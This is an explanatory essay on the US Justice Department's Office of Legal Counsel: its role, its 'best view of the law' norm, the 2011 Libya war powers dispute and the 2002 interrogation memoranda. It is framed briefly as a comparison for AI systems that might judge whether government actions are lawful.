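# The Office of Legal Counsel's norms of independent advice and binding opinions, and what they offer rules for AI legal judgment

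## What the Office of Legal Counsel does

The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC, or the Office) is a small unit of the United States Department of Justice. Its lawyers tell the President and the executive agencies what the law allows them to do. They take hard questions, such as whether a planned action is constitutional, how far an unclear statute reaches, or which of two agencies has read the law correctly. Officials across the executive branch treat the answers as settling the matter, and often no judge considers the same question.

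That makes the Office a useful comparison for AI systems that governments may come to rely on to judge whether an action is lawful. Like an OLC lawyer, such a system would assess the conduct of the government it works for, and often nobody outside the government would check its answer.

### Where the Office sits and who runs it

OLC's authority to give legal advice comes from the Attorney General, who heads the Justice Department. The Judiciary Act of 1789 required the Attorney General to answer questions of law for the President and the heads of departments. The regulation reproduced in eCFR's *Office of the Attorney General* still assigns the Attorney General that duty. According to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Opinions* page, the Attorney General has delegated the preparation of formal opinions to OLC.

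A separate office for this work is fairly recent. Clarke and Epps (2025), both law professors, trace its origins in *The Practice of Executive Constitutionalism*. Conor Clarke worked at OLC from 2017 to 2023. In 1933 the Attorney General assigned opinion-writing to an Assistant Solicitor General. A 1939 memorandum that OLC later published lists that official's other duties, which included executive orders and any Supreme Court briefs the Solicitor General chose to assign. A reorganization in 1950 moved the job to a new Assistant Attorney General, whose division took the name Office of Legal Counsel in 1953.

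The Office remains tiny, with "two dozen or so lawyers" according to an October 2026 Washington Post article quoted in Political Wire's *Small Justice Office Approves Trump's Power Grabs* (2026). Jack Goldsmith, a law professor who led the Office in 2003 and 2004, writes in Executive Functions' *Trump Is the Law for the Executive Branch* (February 2025) that the whole executive branch has more than 20,000 lawyers. The organization chart on the Department of Justice's *Office of Legal Counsel* page, which dates from 2012, shows an Assistant Attorney General at the top, followed by a principal deputy and then four more deputies, each with a legal staff.

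The President appoints the Assistant Attorney General with the Senate's confirmation. T. Elliot Gaiser, formerly the solicitor general of Ohio, has held the post since August 4, 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *T. Elliot Gaiser* profile. The Senate confirmed him 53 to 45, along party lines, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ohio Solicitor General Confirmed to Lead Key DOJ Advisory Office* (2025). Todd Blanche has since replaced Pam Bondi, the Attorney General who swore Gaiser in. Law360's *Trent McCotter Follows Blanche As DOJ's 2nd-In-Command* includes Blanche's confirmation as background. President Trump nominated Gaiser to a federal judgeship in Dallas, then withdrew the nomination on November 30, 2026, after a Texas senator objected. Gaiser was still leading OLC the next day, according to Associated Press' *Trump withdraws judge nomination after outgoing Texas Sen. John Cornyn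 objected* (2026).

### The work

Outsiders know OLC mostly through its answers to legal questions. The White House Counsel, the agencies and other parts of the Justice Department send in these questions, usually because the issue is complex and important or because agencies disagree about it. The Department of Justice's *Office of Legal Counsel* home page lists recent opinions on a range of subjects. In April 2026 the Office addressed whether the Presidential Records Act is constitutional. In August it addressed how a criminal statute on guns in federal buildings applies to post offices, and in October what officials may disclose about supply chains during outbreaks of foodborne illness. An opinion from March 2024 concerns whether the Postal Service must pay for certain retirement benefits for its workers.

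The Office of Legal Counsel advises only the executive branch. *Best Practices for OLC Opinions* (2005), the first of two memoranda in which the Office set down its working rules, excludes advice to Congress, the courts, foreign governments and private parties.

OLC arbitrates when two agencies read the law differently. Its lawyers also comment on whether pending bills are constitutional, help other Justice Department lawyers with court cases, and advise agencies on how to respond to congressional committees' demands for information.

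OLC also reviews every executive order and substantive proclamation "for form and legality" before the President issues it. Its lawyers check that the document is in proper form, that the President has the power to issue it, and that it does not conflict with a statute or the Constitution. A President can bypass this review because it takes place inside the executive branch. In the 2025 overview *The Office of Legal Counsel*, the political scientist Monroe overstates OLC's power by claiming that a new President cannot issue an order without its approval.

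The new administration seems to have sidelined the Office in early 2025. Goldsmith wrote in Executive Functions that several people had told him so, and he pointed to an order rejecting birthright citizenship that contradicted an earlier OLC opinion. His evidence was partly hearsay and partly inference from the uneven quality of the orders, though Clarke and Epps cite New York Times reporting from that April that supports his account. By October 2026, the Washington Post was reporting that OLC had affirmed some of the administration's most contested actions, so the administration was clearly using the Office by then.

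### Formal opinions and informal advice

A formal opinion is a signed memorandum to the executive official who asked the question. OLC also often answers by e-mail and in conversation. The main current statement of its practices is *Best Practices for OLC Legal Advice and Written Opinions* (2010), which David Barron, then the acting head, addressed to the Office's attorneys. Barron described both kinds of advice as "controlling", meaning that officials should treat even a spoken answer as settling the question. Formal opinions differ in that they go through several layers of review and enter the Office's files with the key materials. Monroe, borrowing from a *Harvard Law Review* note, adds that a written text makes it harder for the recipient to exaggerate a qualified answer or hear only half of it.

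The term "formal opinion" can mislead because it has two meanings. The regulation that sets out OLC's duties, Code of Federal Regulations' *General functions* (2023), uses it for the Attorney General's opinions, which OLC drafts, and calls the advice OLC gives agencies in its own name "informal". Barron's memorandum follows the more common usage, in which OLC's own signed opinions count as formal.

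Under the 2010 memorandum, a request to the Office for a formal opinion should raise a concrete question, and someone should have a practical need for the answer, most likely because agencies are in a live dispute. The Office generally avoids questions that are about to come up in the government's own lawsuits. It also avoids judging past conduct.

OLC prefers concrete questions, but Clarke and Epps count at least six major constitutional opinions since the late 1980s that it addressed to general counsels across the executive branch without a particular dispute to resolve. The latest, from January 2025, sets out who counts as an "officer" under the Constitution's Appointments Clause.

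### The other legal offices

Nearly every agency has its own chief lawyer, called a general counsel, and agency lawyers resolve most legal questions in government. They know their agency's statutes and programs far better than OLC does. When they bring a question to OLC, they normally have to include their own analysis. Monroe says that making agencies start with their own lawyers keeps trivial questions from overwhelming a small office and stops agencies from handing over every decision they would rather not make. A few agencies keep the final say in their own fields. Clarke and Epps cite the State Department on the meaning of treaties and the Defense Department on the use of force.

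The White House Counsel works on the President's own staff, close to the politics of each decision. Goldsmith describes the White House as a "hot house" and OLC as "much more detached from presidential wishes", with many career attorneys and a body of past opinions to consider. He once headed the Office and may be inclined to think well of it, but his point about its structure is sound. The White House Counsel has only a handful of lawyers, who cannot research dozens of questions in depth at once. The President decides how to divide the work between the two offices. Some administrations have made OLC the chief interpreter of the law, while others have settled the big questions in a committee of lawyers that the White House Counsel runs.

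OLC's lawyers mostly advise officials who can still change their plans. The Solicitor General, by contrast, argues the government's cases in the Supreme Court, usually to defend something the government has already done. As an advocate, the Solicitor General may make any respectable argument that helps the client.

### A dispute from question to answer

Clarke and Epps imagine two agencies that jointly run an economic sanctions program. The agency heads disagree about whether a proposed round of sanctions would violate the Due Process Clause of the Constitution, which requires the government to use fair procedures before it takes away someone's liberty or property. Lawyers at one agency think the plan is fine, while lawyers at the other think the targets must first get notice and a chance to respond.

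Neither agency can order the other to give way. If both heads serve at the pleasure of the President, a 1979 executive order requires them to submit the dispute to the Attorney General, and in practice it goes to OLC. Each agency submits its position in writing and can reply to the other's. OLC's lawyers then do their own research and send back a signed opinion. If they conclude that the plan is unlawful as it stands, they look for a lawful version, which here might mean adding a notice period. Both agencies then act on the opinion, and OLC avoids calling either one the "losing" party.

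### Why the answer is often the last word

Goldsmith observes that most of what the executive branch does is not subject to review in court. Part of the reason is the requirement of standing, which means that a federal court will hear a case only from someone the challenged action has concretely injured. Officials can break many of the legal rules that bind the government without injuring any particular person in this way. For example, a disagreement between two agencies about who must pay a bill may never affect an outsider.

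Secrecy keeps other cases out of court, because people cannot easily challenge a program they do not know exists. The Washington Post reported that much of OLC's work, particularly on national security, stays out of public view.

Time also limits the role courts can play. An OLC opinion on the Treasury's cash balance and the federal debt limit is dated July 8, 2021, and the limit was due to return on August 1. A lawsuit would not normally finish in those three and a half weeks, and the Office did not publish the opinion until April 2024. Decisions about military force can be even faster. Clarke and Epps mention a President considering whether to send troops to Yemen, and note that Presidents often have to interpret their own powers with little prospect of a court ruling.

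Another reason is that when OLC tells an agency that a plan is illegal and the agency drops it, no one has anything to sue over. A court may eventually review a plan that OLC wrongly approved, but it will almost never review advice that wrongly stopped the government from doing something it was entitled to do.

Even a lawsuit may not settle whether an OLC opinion is correct. In 2014 OLC issued an opinion on the Obama administration's plan to defer the deportation of certain immigrants. Texas and other states sued, and a federal appeals court ruled against the administration without directly addressing the opinion. The Supreme Court then split four to four, so it issued no ruling of its own and the appeals court's decision stood. A later Attorney General, William Barr, withdrew the opinion.

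Courts can still strike down actions that OLC has approved, and the same Washington Post article reported that judges had done so in some recent cases. But the Office avoids questions already headed for litigation, so the questions it answers tend to be ones that courts will not reach soon or at all. In the 2010 memorandum, Barron gave this as a reason for care, because OLC's advice on such questions "may effectively be the final word on the controlling law".

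### The four norms

The Office says four norms govern this work. Its lawyers give their best view of the law, meaning what they believe the law most likely requires, whether or not the client wants that answer. They follow written practices for accepting questions and for preparing, reviewing and publishing opinions. They respect the Office's own precedents and depart from them only for special reasons. Executive officials must treat the Office's advice as binding unless the Attorney General, the President or a court overrides it.

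## What "the best view of the law" means

The main official statement of the norm of giving the best view of the law is the Office of Legal Counsel's 2010 memorandum. In it, David Barron instructed the Office's lawyers to base their advice on the Office's "best understanding of what the law requires", which he contrasted with an advocate's defense of whatever an agency or the administration proposes. The lawyers must also address the serious arguments on every side, including ones that no agency has raised. If a deadline leaves them too little time for a thorough answer, they must tell the client.

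The explicit standard was only about ten years old when Barron described these principles as longstanding. Goldsmith (2018), in *Executive Branch Crisis Lawyering and the "Best View"*, credits its first extended defense to a 2000 law review article by Randolph Moss, who headed OLC under President Clinton. Moss and other Clinton-era OLC officials then used the phrase "best view" in the 2004 Principles, which they wrote in response to the Bush administration's opinions on interrogation. The Office's own 2005 memorandum used the phrase "the correct answer on the law". Earlier Attorneys General held a range of views. Robert Jackson, who served Franklin Roosevelt, thought a President should get the benefit of a reasonable doubt about the law, while Griffin Bell, who served Jimmy Carter, wrote of a duty to define the limits of executive action neutrally.

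### What each standard lets an adviser say

An adviser who follows the best-view standard asks which answer is most likely correct. Under the reasonable-view standard, the adviser asks whether a respectable argument supports what the client wants to do, and may approve the action even if another reading is better. An advocate builds the strongest case for the client and need not believe it, because an opponent will answer and a judge will decide. Unlike an advocate, the reasonable-view adviser still judges whether the argument is good enough to act on, and can refuse if it is not.

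Suppose an agency wants to take some action under an unclear statute. Its adviser gives reading A a 55 percent chance of being correct, reading B 35 percent and reading C 10 percent. The action is lawful only under B, so the adviser believes there is a 65 percent chance that it is unlawful.

| Standard | Answer without a stated confidence | Answer with a stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Best view | "The action is unlawful." | "The action is probably unlawful. I put the chance at 65 percent." |
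| Reasonable view | "There is a reasonable legal basis for the action." | "There is a reasonable legal basis, but I think there is a 65 percent chance that the action is unlawful." |
| Advocacy | "The statute means B, so the action is lawful." | An advocate would not normally give one, since it would damage the case. |

An official who hears only "unlawful" cannot tell a 65 percent judgment from a 99 percent one. Knowing the number, the official can decide whether to redesign the plan, ask Congress to change the statute or take the matter to the President. Trevor Morrison, a law professor at Columbia, argues in *Libya, "Hostilities," the Office of Legal Counsel* (2011) that a President might justify departing from OLC's answer in rare cases, especially if OLC itself agreed that the question was extremely close. Barron's memorandum does not require OLC to state how close a question was.

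Including the number weakens the reasonable-view answer more, because the official who asked for approval now has written advice that the plan is probably illegal. Both advisers have given the official the same information, and they differ only over who decides what to do with it. The best-view adviser treats the more likely answer as the one the government must follow, while the reasonable-view adviser lets the client decide whether to take the risk.

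The choice between them also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Across 100 separate questions with these same odds, a reasonable-view adviser would approve every action, and about 65 would be unlawful if the adviser's probabilities are accurate. A best-view adviser would block every action, including about 35 lawful ones. If the two mistakes are equally bad, blocking is the better policy. Approval is better only if wrongly blocking an action is more than about 1.9 times as bad as wrongly approving one (65 divided by 35), which might be true in an emergency. Moss would reject this calculation, because the harm from obeying a statute is not evidence of what the statute means. He argued that adopting a less persuasive reading to help a policy is inconsistent with the very concept of law.

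When the odds are more even, "best" could mean either the most likely reading of the law or the most likely answer to the client's question. Suppose the adviser instead gives a 40 percent chance to reading A, which forbids the action, and 35 and 25 percent to B and C, which both allow it. A is still the most likely reading, but the adviser thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the action is lawful. The 2010 memorandum does not settle which meaning applies. Officials mostly want to know whether they may act, so the 60 percent seems the better guide.

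### The argument for the best view

The case for holding OLC to the best view has three premises:

1. The President has a constitutional duty to execute the law faithfully, and the President's lawyers should help with that duty.
2. No opponent argues the other side when OLC gives advice.
3. OLC's answer may be final, because a court is unlikely to decide the question.

From these, defenders of the norm conclude that the Office should state what the law most likely requires.

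The duty comes from the Constitution, which requires the President to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". Moss thought the word "faithfully" ruled out executing the law in a merely reasonable or colorable way. Mary DeRosa, a former legal adviser to the National Security Council, agrees in *National Security Lawyering* (2018). She observes that private lawyers often list a client's options and let the client decide how much legal risk to accept, but a President must try to be right.

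This is a good reason for a President not to shop for convenient arguments. It does not directly establish a rule for OLC, because the duty falls on the President, who could in good faith listen to several lawyers and choose among their answers. Morrison supports the best-view norm, but he accepts that the Constitution does not require an OLC or require that its opinions carry special weight.

OLC does sometimes hear opposing arguments. When two agencies disagree, each has good reason to attack the other's argument. But when the whole administration wants the same thing, nobody has much reason to argue against it. On national security, senior lawyers from the main agencies have often met as a "Lawyers Group" to work out joint advice, and DeRosa thinks the support of colleagues makes it easier for a lawyer to deliver bad news. But the group's members all work for the same President, and *National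 Security Lawyering in the Post-War Era*, which draws on interviews with former national security lawyers from four administrations, concludes that even at its best the group did not adequately protect the rule of law.

Even where no opponent exists, the premise supports a weaker duty than giving the best view of the law. An adviser could make up for the missing opponent by setting out both sides fully, and then leave the choice to the official.

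Finality is the most persuasive of the three. Goldsmith explains that the government's advocates can settle for a reasonable argument because a judge can correct them, but that justification doesn't apply when there is no judge.

Congress is often a poor substitute for the courts. DeRosa describes how Senator Jay Rockefeller learned of a secret surveillance program at a White House briefing in 2003. Secrecy rules barred him from consulting his staff or a lawyer, so he wrote out his doubts by hand, sent them to the Vice President and kept a copy in a sealed envelope. Still, courts sometimes rule on national security questions, as the Supreme Court did several times on detention at Guantanamo Bay. If finality were the only reason for the best-view standard, OLC could relax it whenever a lawsuit was certain. The 2010 memorandum makes no such exception, though the Office tends to avoid questions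 that are certain to be litigated.

### Whose best view?

Bob Bauer, White House Counsel under President Obama, objects in *The National Security Lawyer, In Crisis* (2018) that the law often has no best reading, and that when it does, that reading is sometimes only barely the best. He adds that lawyers' disagreements about the law tend to follow their disagreements about policy. Moss had already argued that the best view is the reading that most coherently explains the relevant principles and precedents, and that judges look for such readings every day. Bauer replies that judges have a long record of deferring to the President on national security. He says that in practice the best view is whichever one OLC's lawyers have adopted.

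The Office's own memoranda partly support this objection. As Goldsmith points out, the 2005 memorandum directed lawyers to focus on the original meaning of the Constitution's text. In 2010 Barron gave them a longer list of sources, including the Constitution's structure and purpose and the precedents of courts and the executive branch. Two honest lawyers following different memoranda could reach opposite best views of the same clause.

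DeRosa accepts that no standard can guarantee the right answer. She defends the best view as a "regulative ideal", a goal that guides people's work even if they never fully reach it. A lawyer looking for the best reading has something to aim at besides the client's wishes. The objection also applies to a standard that asks only for a reasonable reading, because lawyers who cannot agree on which reading is best will often disagree about which readings are reasonable.

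Another objection is that OLC's lawyers rely on the executive branch's own sources. They ordinarily give great weight to past opinions of the Office and of Attorneys General, and under the 2010 memorandum their analysis may reflect the "institutional traditions and competencies" of the executive branch. On questions about presidential power, they also look closely at what earlier Presidents did. Bauer compares the result to tennis on a court that the executive branch has built for itself. Given these sources, Morrison stresses that OLC gives *its* best view, which may protect the President's powers more than an outsider's would.

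Suppose, in the invented example, that earlier OLC opinions favor reading B, and the adviser gives them enough weight to raise B from 35 percent to 55 percent. The adviser can then sincerely call the action lawful, while an outsider who ignores those opinions would still call it unlawful. The next adviser will have this new opinion as a source too.

OLC's reliance on the executive branch's past conduct has a reasonable defense. Where courts have said little, that conduct may be much of the evidence about what the law allows, and following it keeps the rules steady from one President to the next. But it also means that OLC's best view is an honest insider's view, and people outside the executive branch should read it that way. Moving to the reasonable-view standard would not help, because the same lawyers would use the same sources to meet a lower standard.

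### The Libya dispute of 2011

In the spring of 2011, President Obama had to choose between the best view of the law and a reasonable one. On March 19 he had ordered air strikes in Libya, where Muammar Qaddafi's forces were attacking civilians. The United Nations Security Council had approved force to protect them, but Congress had not.

OLC first had to decide whether the President could order the Libya operation on his own authority. In its April 1 opinion, it recounted the Libyan government's escalating violence and concluded that he could. Harold Koh, the State Department's chief lawyer, later summarized the reasoning for a Senate committee in *Libya and War Powers* (2011). In his account, the President could reasonably find that the operation served important national interests, including regional stability. The operation was also too limited in "nature, scope, and duration" to count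 as a war that needed Congress's prior approval.

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 posed a separate problem. Under it, a President who sends forces into "hostilities" without Congress's authorization must report to Congress within 48 hours and normally withdraw them within 60 days after that. For Libya, the 60 days ended on May 20. The statute does not define "hostilities".

By then the American role had shrunk. NATO had taken command in early April, and the United States mostly supplied intelligence and refueled other countries' aircraft. But Morrison quotes a New York Times report from June that, since the handover, American warplanes had struck Libyan air defenses about 60 times and American drones had fired missiles about 30 times.

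Goldsmith reconstructs the legal advice from a book by the journalist Charlie Savage. Around May 10, Bauer warned Obama that the deadline was coming. Jeh Johnson, the Defense Department's top lawyer, indicated that the use of force could not lawfully continue after May 20. He thought the administration would have a stronger case if it ended the air strikes and kept to refueling and surveillance. Caroline Krass, the acting head of OLC, appeared to agree, as did the National Security Council's top lawyer. Attorney General Eric Holder joined the discussion late and backed OLC.

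In a talk summarized in Lawfare's *Liveblogging Session 7*, Savage said Krass and Johnson had argued that the United States would no longer be in hostilities if it stopped firing missiles. On their view, the President did not have to leave Libya. This was the kind of lawful alternative that OLC's lawyers try to find when they reject a plan, though NATO's aircraft would face much greater danger without American weapons.

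Bauer and his White House lawyers worked with Koh on a different reading, under which the strikes could continue. Koh defended it before the Senate committee on June 28. He argued that the operation fell outside the 60-day rule because of four limits taken together:

- The mission was narrow, with American forces supporting a NATO operation to protect civilians.
- American forces faced little danger. They had suffered no casualties and were not exchanging fire with the enemy.
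- With no ground troops in Libya, the fighting was unlikely to grow into a larger war.
- The United States was using modest force, far less than in its 1999 bombing campaign in Kosovo.

Koh relied heavily on how the executive branch had read the statute before. In 1975 the chief lawyers of the State and Defense Departments had told Congress that "hostilities" meant American units "actively engaged in exchanges of fire" with enemy units. Later administrations had not applied the 60-day rule in Lebanon, Grenada or Somalia, although American troops died in all three. Koh acknowledged that reasonable people could disagree, and said he might have reached another conclusion if any of the four limits had been missing.

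The opposing case began with the ordinary meaning of "hostilities". Goldsmith thought the statute's text, structure and history plainly covered the bombing, though he had also written at the time that there was "no clear legal answer". Koh himself cited a 1973 House report that works against him, because according to the report the drafters chose "hostilities" over "armed conflict" as the somewhat broader term. His reading also gives great weight to whether Americans are in danger, which would leave a President freer to bomb from a safe distance than to put troops at risk. That follows from some of Congress's worries after Vietnam, but it strains the meaning of "hostilities".

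Obama sided with Bauer and Koh, and the strikes continued after May 20. By Savage's account, Bauer had told Obama that the reading was "legally available". Bauer later told Goldsmith that he had considered it reasonable. The administration explained its position to Congress on June 15. Two days later, *President Obama Rejected DOJ and DOD Advice, and Sided with Harold Koh* (Goldsmith, 2011) discussed a newspaper story by Savage that revealed the split among the lawyers.

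The President has the power to override OLC, so the criticism was mostly about how he had done it. Morrison quotes press reports that the White House told agency lawyers to send their views to Bauer, who passed them to Obama, so OLC's answer reached the President as one opinion among several. Morrison argued that OLC should have gathered the agencies' views itself, and that the President should then have treated its conclusion as final in all but the most extreme circumstances. Other government lawyers may be looking only for the best defense of their client's policy, and he warned that if Presidents routinely prefer those lawyers' answers, OLC will start slanting its own to stay relevant. Morrison was writing within weeks of the decision and doubted that the press accounts were complete, but the account in Savage's later book supports their outline.

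No judge decided who was right about "hostilities". Representative Dennis Kucinich sued over the Libya operation, but a federal court dismissed his case for lack of standing, according to Marquette Law School's faculty blog.

### Bauer and Goldsmith on crises

Seven years later, Bauer argued that the best view is the wrong standard for a national security crisis. He drew mainly on two cases. In 1940 Attorney General Jackson approved Roosevelt's plan to give Britain destroyers in exchange for the use of military bases. In 1962 President Kennedy decided to blockade Cuba, and his lawyers then found a justification. Bauer called Jackson's legal position "fundamentally preposterous". Yet historians have been kind to the lawyers in both cases, largely because the policies succeeded. Bauer saw no sign that either President would have given up a vital policy because his lawyers thought another reading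 of the law was better.

Bauer would therefore let lawyers in a crisis support the President's policy with any reasonable reading of the law they hold in good faith. The White House Counsel, or another senior lawyer whom the President chooses, would lead the work. OLC would contribute but not make the final decision, and would keep its usual role on ordinary questions. In return, the administration would have to tell the public its legal position and how its lawyers had organized their work.

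Bauer gives two main reasons. Lawyers could stop pretending that a stretched reading is the best one, as Jackson had done. And a President could follow a reasonable reading without appearing to defy the law. Once OLC has announced a "best view", a President who rejects it suffers serious political damage, even if that view was only slightly better than the alternative. This is a fair complaint about opinions that give only a conclusion, but it would be weaker if OLC said how confident it was, since the President could then point out that the question was close. Bauer considers letting OLC offer a range of options, but he thinks the Office would lose its claim to a leading role.

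Goldsmith concedes that the best view has rarely, if ever, prevailed in a crisis. But what lawyers have done does not show what the law permits. He argues that Bauer never explains how a President complies with the law by acting on a reading that is, by assumption, worse than another, when no court will review the choice.

He also doubts that Bauer's limits would hold, because Bauer doesn't define "crisis" or "reasonable" precisely. Libya shows how broadly both words can be read. Libya did not threaten the United States, the early fear of a massacre had eased by May, and the President was choosing between air strikes and a smaller supporting role, so the situation is hard to call an emergency. Bauer found the administration's reading of the statute reasonable, while Goldsmith saw "serious weaknesses" in it.

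Bauer himself portrays lawyers as self-confident people under great pressure who seldom believe they are cheating, which makes this problem worse because such lawyers will probably stretch any soft limit. Goldsmith sees this as one attraction of a higher standard, even an unrealistic one. A lawyer who falls a little short of the best view may still give reasonable advice, whereas falling short of a reasonable view means giving wrong advice.

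He also doesn't expect the public disclosure that Bauer relies on. The administration did not candidly explain how it had reached its decision in any of Bauer's historical cases, and many crises involve classified facts. Libya partly fits this pattern. The administration published its legal position, but only 26 days after the deadline had passed, and the public learned from the press that OLC had disagreed.

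Goldsmith describes his own position as "squishy", somewhere between the two standards. Both men also favor the offices they once ran. Bauer would put the White House Counsel in charge, while Goldsmith prefers to keep a large role for the Justice Department but does not insist that it always lead. According to another reply to Bauer, excerpted by Lawfare, he exaggerates the gap between his approach and the best view.

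DeRosa accepts more of Bauer's account than Goldsmith does but still rejects Bauer's exception for crises. She agrees that lawyers must work closely with policymakers in a crisis, and she thinks the lawyers of 1940 and 1962 acted appropriately. But she argues that most national security problems feel like crises to the people handling them, so the exception would soon become the rule. She would keep the best-view standard and accept that lawyers may occasionally have to depart from it, provided that they and the President face criticism when they do.

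Her solution leaves one of Bauer's problems unsolved. If departing from the best view is difficult, lawyers have a reason to present a stretched reading as the best one. Despite its faults, the Libya decision avoided this problem at OLC, because Krass did not have to endorse a reading she thought was wrong and the President took responsibility for acting on a different one.

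## Independent judgment in an office that serves the President

Caroline Krass exercised independent judgment in 2011 when she advised that the Libya strikes could not lawfully continue, even though she had ties to the Obama White House. She had recently spent two years on the White House Counsel's staff and needed White House approval for her senior post at OLC, as the Yale law professor Ackerman notes in *Lost Inside the Beltway* (2011).

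People use "independence" to mean three things that do not always go together: reaching your own conclusion about the law, whatever the client hopes to hear; being protected from dismissal; and not caring whether the client achieves its aims. A federal judge ideally has all three, while OLC claims only the first.

In its 2010 memorandum, the Office of Legal Counsel told its lawyers to give "candid, independent, and principled advice" even when policymakers would dislike it, but it gave them no job protection. To protect their judgment, the Office does not ordinarily circulate drafts outside OLC. Justice Department leaders may suggest views for it to seek, but OLC must reach its own conclusion. Under the memorandum, the Office is also responsible for "facilitating the work of the Executive Branch and the objectives of the President" as far as the law allows. For this reason OLC, unlike a court,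 suggests lawful alternatives to a plan it rejects.

A lawyer can want the President to succeed and still tell him that a plan is illegal. Even Elliot Richardson, the Attorney General who resigned in 1973 rather than fire the Watergate prosecutor, thought that legal advice to a President "needs to have the political dimension clearly in view" (quoted in Goldsmith, Executive Functions). The danger is that a helpful lawyer can start to see the law as the client does. Morrison, who defends the Office, acknowledges this danger.

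### What supports independent judgment without tenure

Career lawyers are supposed to carry the Office's habits from one administration to the next. Dawn Johnsen, acting head of the Office in 1997 and 1998, described most of its lawyers as career employees who work under several political appointees (*All the President's Lawyers*, 2007). Ackerman saw much less continuity. Before Jimmy Carter's presidency, only the head and one deputy were political appointees. By 2011, political appointees generally held all the leading positions, most of the younger lawyers left within two or three years, and only two or three senior counsel stayed on. Both descriptions can be right, since lawyers in career positions may still leave after a few years. But when most of them do, very few people remain who remember how the Office handled the last President's demands.

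The President has a selfish reason to tolerate OLC's refusals, because its approval reassures the public only if people believe it would have rejected an illegal plan. Morrison calls this "executive self-binding", a term from the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule. The President gains credibility by accepting a limit that would hinder a President acting in bad faith. Posner and Vermeule do not apply the idea to OLC. They think its job is to be "Keeper of the Presidential Fig Leaf", and that a President may treat it as "just another adviser" if it refuses. The incentive is also weak for secret programs, because approving a program nobody knows about does not increase public trust.

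The Office can protect its judgment only if officials keep asking for it. Morrison thinks OLC should normally be asked about significant questions of presidential power, questions on which it already has a body of opinions, and policies likely to cause controversy. An administration that routinely sends such questions there will find it awkward to stop when the answer looks unwelcome. But lawyers who value being consulted also risk losing that role. Margulies (2012), in *Reforming Lawyers into Irrelevance*, warns that a President may stop consulting lawyers who give too little weight to his interests.

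As a last resort, the lawyers can resign. In March 2004 Goldsmith, Deputy Attorney General James Comey and Attorney General John Ashcroft refused to certify that a secret warrantless surveillance program was lawful. Ashcroft was critically ill, and Johnsen recounts that the White House pressed him to approve it anyway. According to Morrison, the White House threatened to go ahead without them, and almost all of the department's leaders prepared to resign. The White House accepted the changes they wanted only after that. The threat to resign was powerful partly because so many people made it, since a President can replace a single lawyer with much less embarrassment.

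### The interrogation memoranda

Less than two years earlier, the Office had approved harsh interrogations in a memorandum that its own lawyers later abandoned. David Margolis, a longtime Justice Department official, gives the main dates in the decision that closed the department's inquiry, *Memorandum of Decision Regarding the Objections to the Findings of Professional Misconduct* (2010).

In April 2002, after the arrest of Abu Zubaydah, the CIA asked OLC what the federal torture statute prohibited, and it later asked OLC to approve specific interrogation techniques. The agency described Abu Zubaydah as one of the highest-ranking members of al Qaeda. On August 1, Jay Bybee, then head of OLC, signed a classified memorandum for the CIA on Abu Zubaydah's interrogation and an unclassified one interpreting the statute for the White House Counsel, Alberto Gonzales. Bybee's deputy, John Yoo, had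 drafted the unclassified memorandum. In March 2003, Yoo signed a memorandum for the Defense Department.

The statute applies to officials who torture prisoners outside the United States. It defines torture as an act "specifically intended to inflict severe physical or mental pain or suffering". In the unclassified memorandum, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Standards of Conduct for Interrogation under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A* (2002), Bybee and Yoo read each part of this definition narrowly, then argued that even torture might go unpunished:

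- **Intent.** An interrogator who knew that he would cause severe pain was not guilty unless causing it was his "precise objective". They admitted that a jury would probably infer this intent from his knowledge.
- **Physical pain.** To be "severe", pain had to be as intense as the pain of a serious injury "such as organ failure, impairment of bodily function, or even death".
- **Mental pain.** The harm had to last a significant time, for example months or years, and come from one of the causes in the statute, such as a threat of imminent death.
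- **The President's war powers.** Prosecuting an interrogator might unconstitutionally interfere with the President's authority to conduct the war against al Qaeda.
- **Defenses.** Necessity or self-defense might justify methods that would otherwise violate the statute.

The test for physical pain came from laws on health benefits. Those laws define an emergency by symptoms, "including severe pain", that would lead an ordinary person to expect serious harm without immediate treatment. In these laws severe pain is a warning sign, and people can be in severe pain from conditions that threaten no organ. Bybee and Yoo turned the warning sign into a minimum, counting pain as severe only if it reached the level that would normally accompany serious harm. They acknowledged that the laws addressed a "substantially different subject".

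Bybee and Yoo left out the best evidence against their argument about war powers. Johnsen points out that they ignored Congress's war powers, including its power to make rules for the armed forces and for captures. They also did not cite *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. Robert Jackson, by then a justice, wrote a famous opinion in that case about Congress's authority to limit the President. Bybee and Yoo could have tried to explain why the case did not apply, but by leaving it out they gave their client no indication of how weak the argument was.

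Few people had a chance to object. Gonzales had set up an informal "war council" whose key members included Yoo and David Addington, Vice President Cheney's counsel. Ackerman writes that Yoo took part in its meetings but skipped OLC's usual consultation. Ackerman cites Martin Lederman, who worked at OLC when Bybee signed the memorandum and did not know it existed until it became public. Most of the experienced staff who were supposed to keep the Office honest had never seen the memorandum, so they could not correct it.

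In the spring of 2004, photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib, in Iraq, became public. On June 8 the Washington Post reported that it had obtained the August 2002 memorandum. Goldsmith, who then led OLC, withdrew it that month. He resigned after nine months in the job and later wrote that important people in the administration had come to question "my fortitude for the job, and my reliability".

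Daniel Levin, the acting head who followed him, signed a replacement on December 30, 2004, that called torture "abhorrent". According to the ACLU's *OLC Memo* (2005), the replacement rejected the comparison with organ failure and accepted that severe physical suffering could be distinct from severe pain. Johnsen notes that Levin dropped the argument about war powers without disavowing it. A footnote stated that the Office's earlier conclusions would have been the same under the new analysis. OLC continued to treat waterboarding, which makes a prisoner feel that he is drowning, as lawful for the rest of the Bush administration. David Barron withdrew the remaining CIA interrogation opinions in April 2009, after Obama took office.

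### The professional-conduct review

The Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility, which investigates misconduct by the department's lawyers, opened a full inquiry in October 2004 and issued its final report in July 2009. According to JURIST's *DOJ clears Bush administration lawyers of professional misconduct allegations* (2010), the investigators concluded that Yoo had committed "intentional professional misconduct" by violating his duty to exercise independent legal judgment, and that Bybee had acted in "reckless disregard" of the same duty. They planned to notify the state bars, which could have ended both men's careers as lawyers.

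Margolis overruled the investigators in January 2010. Under their own framework, misconduct required a lawyer to violate a known and unambiguous standard, and Margolis was not convinced that they had identified one. He also noted that their reasoning had shifted. In their second draft, they said they knew of no authority for using unrelated statutes to interpret an ambiguous term. In the final report, they accepted the technique and objected only to relying on the health-benefits laws.

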